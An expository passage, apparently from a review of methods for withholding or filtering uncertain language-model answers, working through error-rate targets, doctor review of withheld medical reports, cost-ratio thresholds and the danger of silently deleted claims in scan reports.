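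For a short factual answer with one claim, deleting the claim is the same as withholding the answer. The operator still has to choose between the two standards, and the choice matters most when the score is poor. Suppose a quarter of the answers are wrong and the target is 5%. If the score ranks answers perfectly, the all-questions standard allows 80 of every 100 answers to be released, and 5 of those 80 (6%) are wrong. If the score is random, the standard allows 20, and 5 of those (25%) are wrong. An operator who wants readers to trust the answers they see should therefore use the released-text standard.

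The case for withholding is strongest for medical reports that an expert can review. In Gui and colleagues' scheme, withheld reports go to doctors, so patients still get a report but doctors do more work. The minimum share withheld sets the minimum amount of that work. If 30% of the machine's reports are unsound and the target is 5% of those released, doctors must write or correct at least 26% of all reports, and more if the score doesn't perfectly separate sound reports from unsound ones.

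Kotte suggests setting the target error rate to the cost of withholding an answer divided by the cost of an error. If reviewing a withheld report costs $20 and an undetected error costs $400 on average, the target is 5%. But this ratio is the break-even point for a single report, while the target is an average over all released reports. A group that averages 5% may include reports with a 15% chance of error, which would be worth reviewing. The target should therefore be lower than the ratio.

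Deletion is risky in a report on a medical scan because a reader can mistake an omission for a normal finding. If the filter removes a doubtful sentence about an enlarged heart, a doctor may assume that the heart looked normal. The system could mark where it deleted something, but the doctor would then have to examine the scan to fill the gap, which is much of the work the machine's report was supposed to save.
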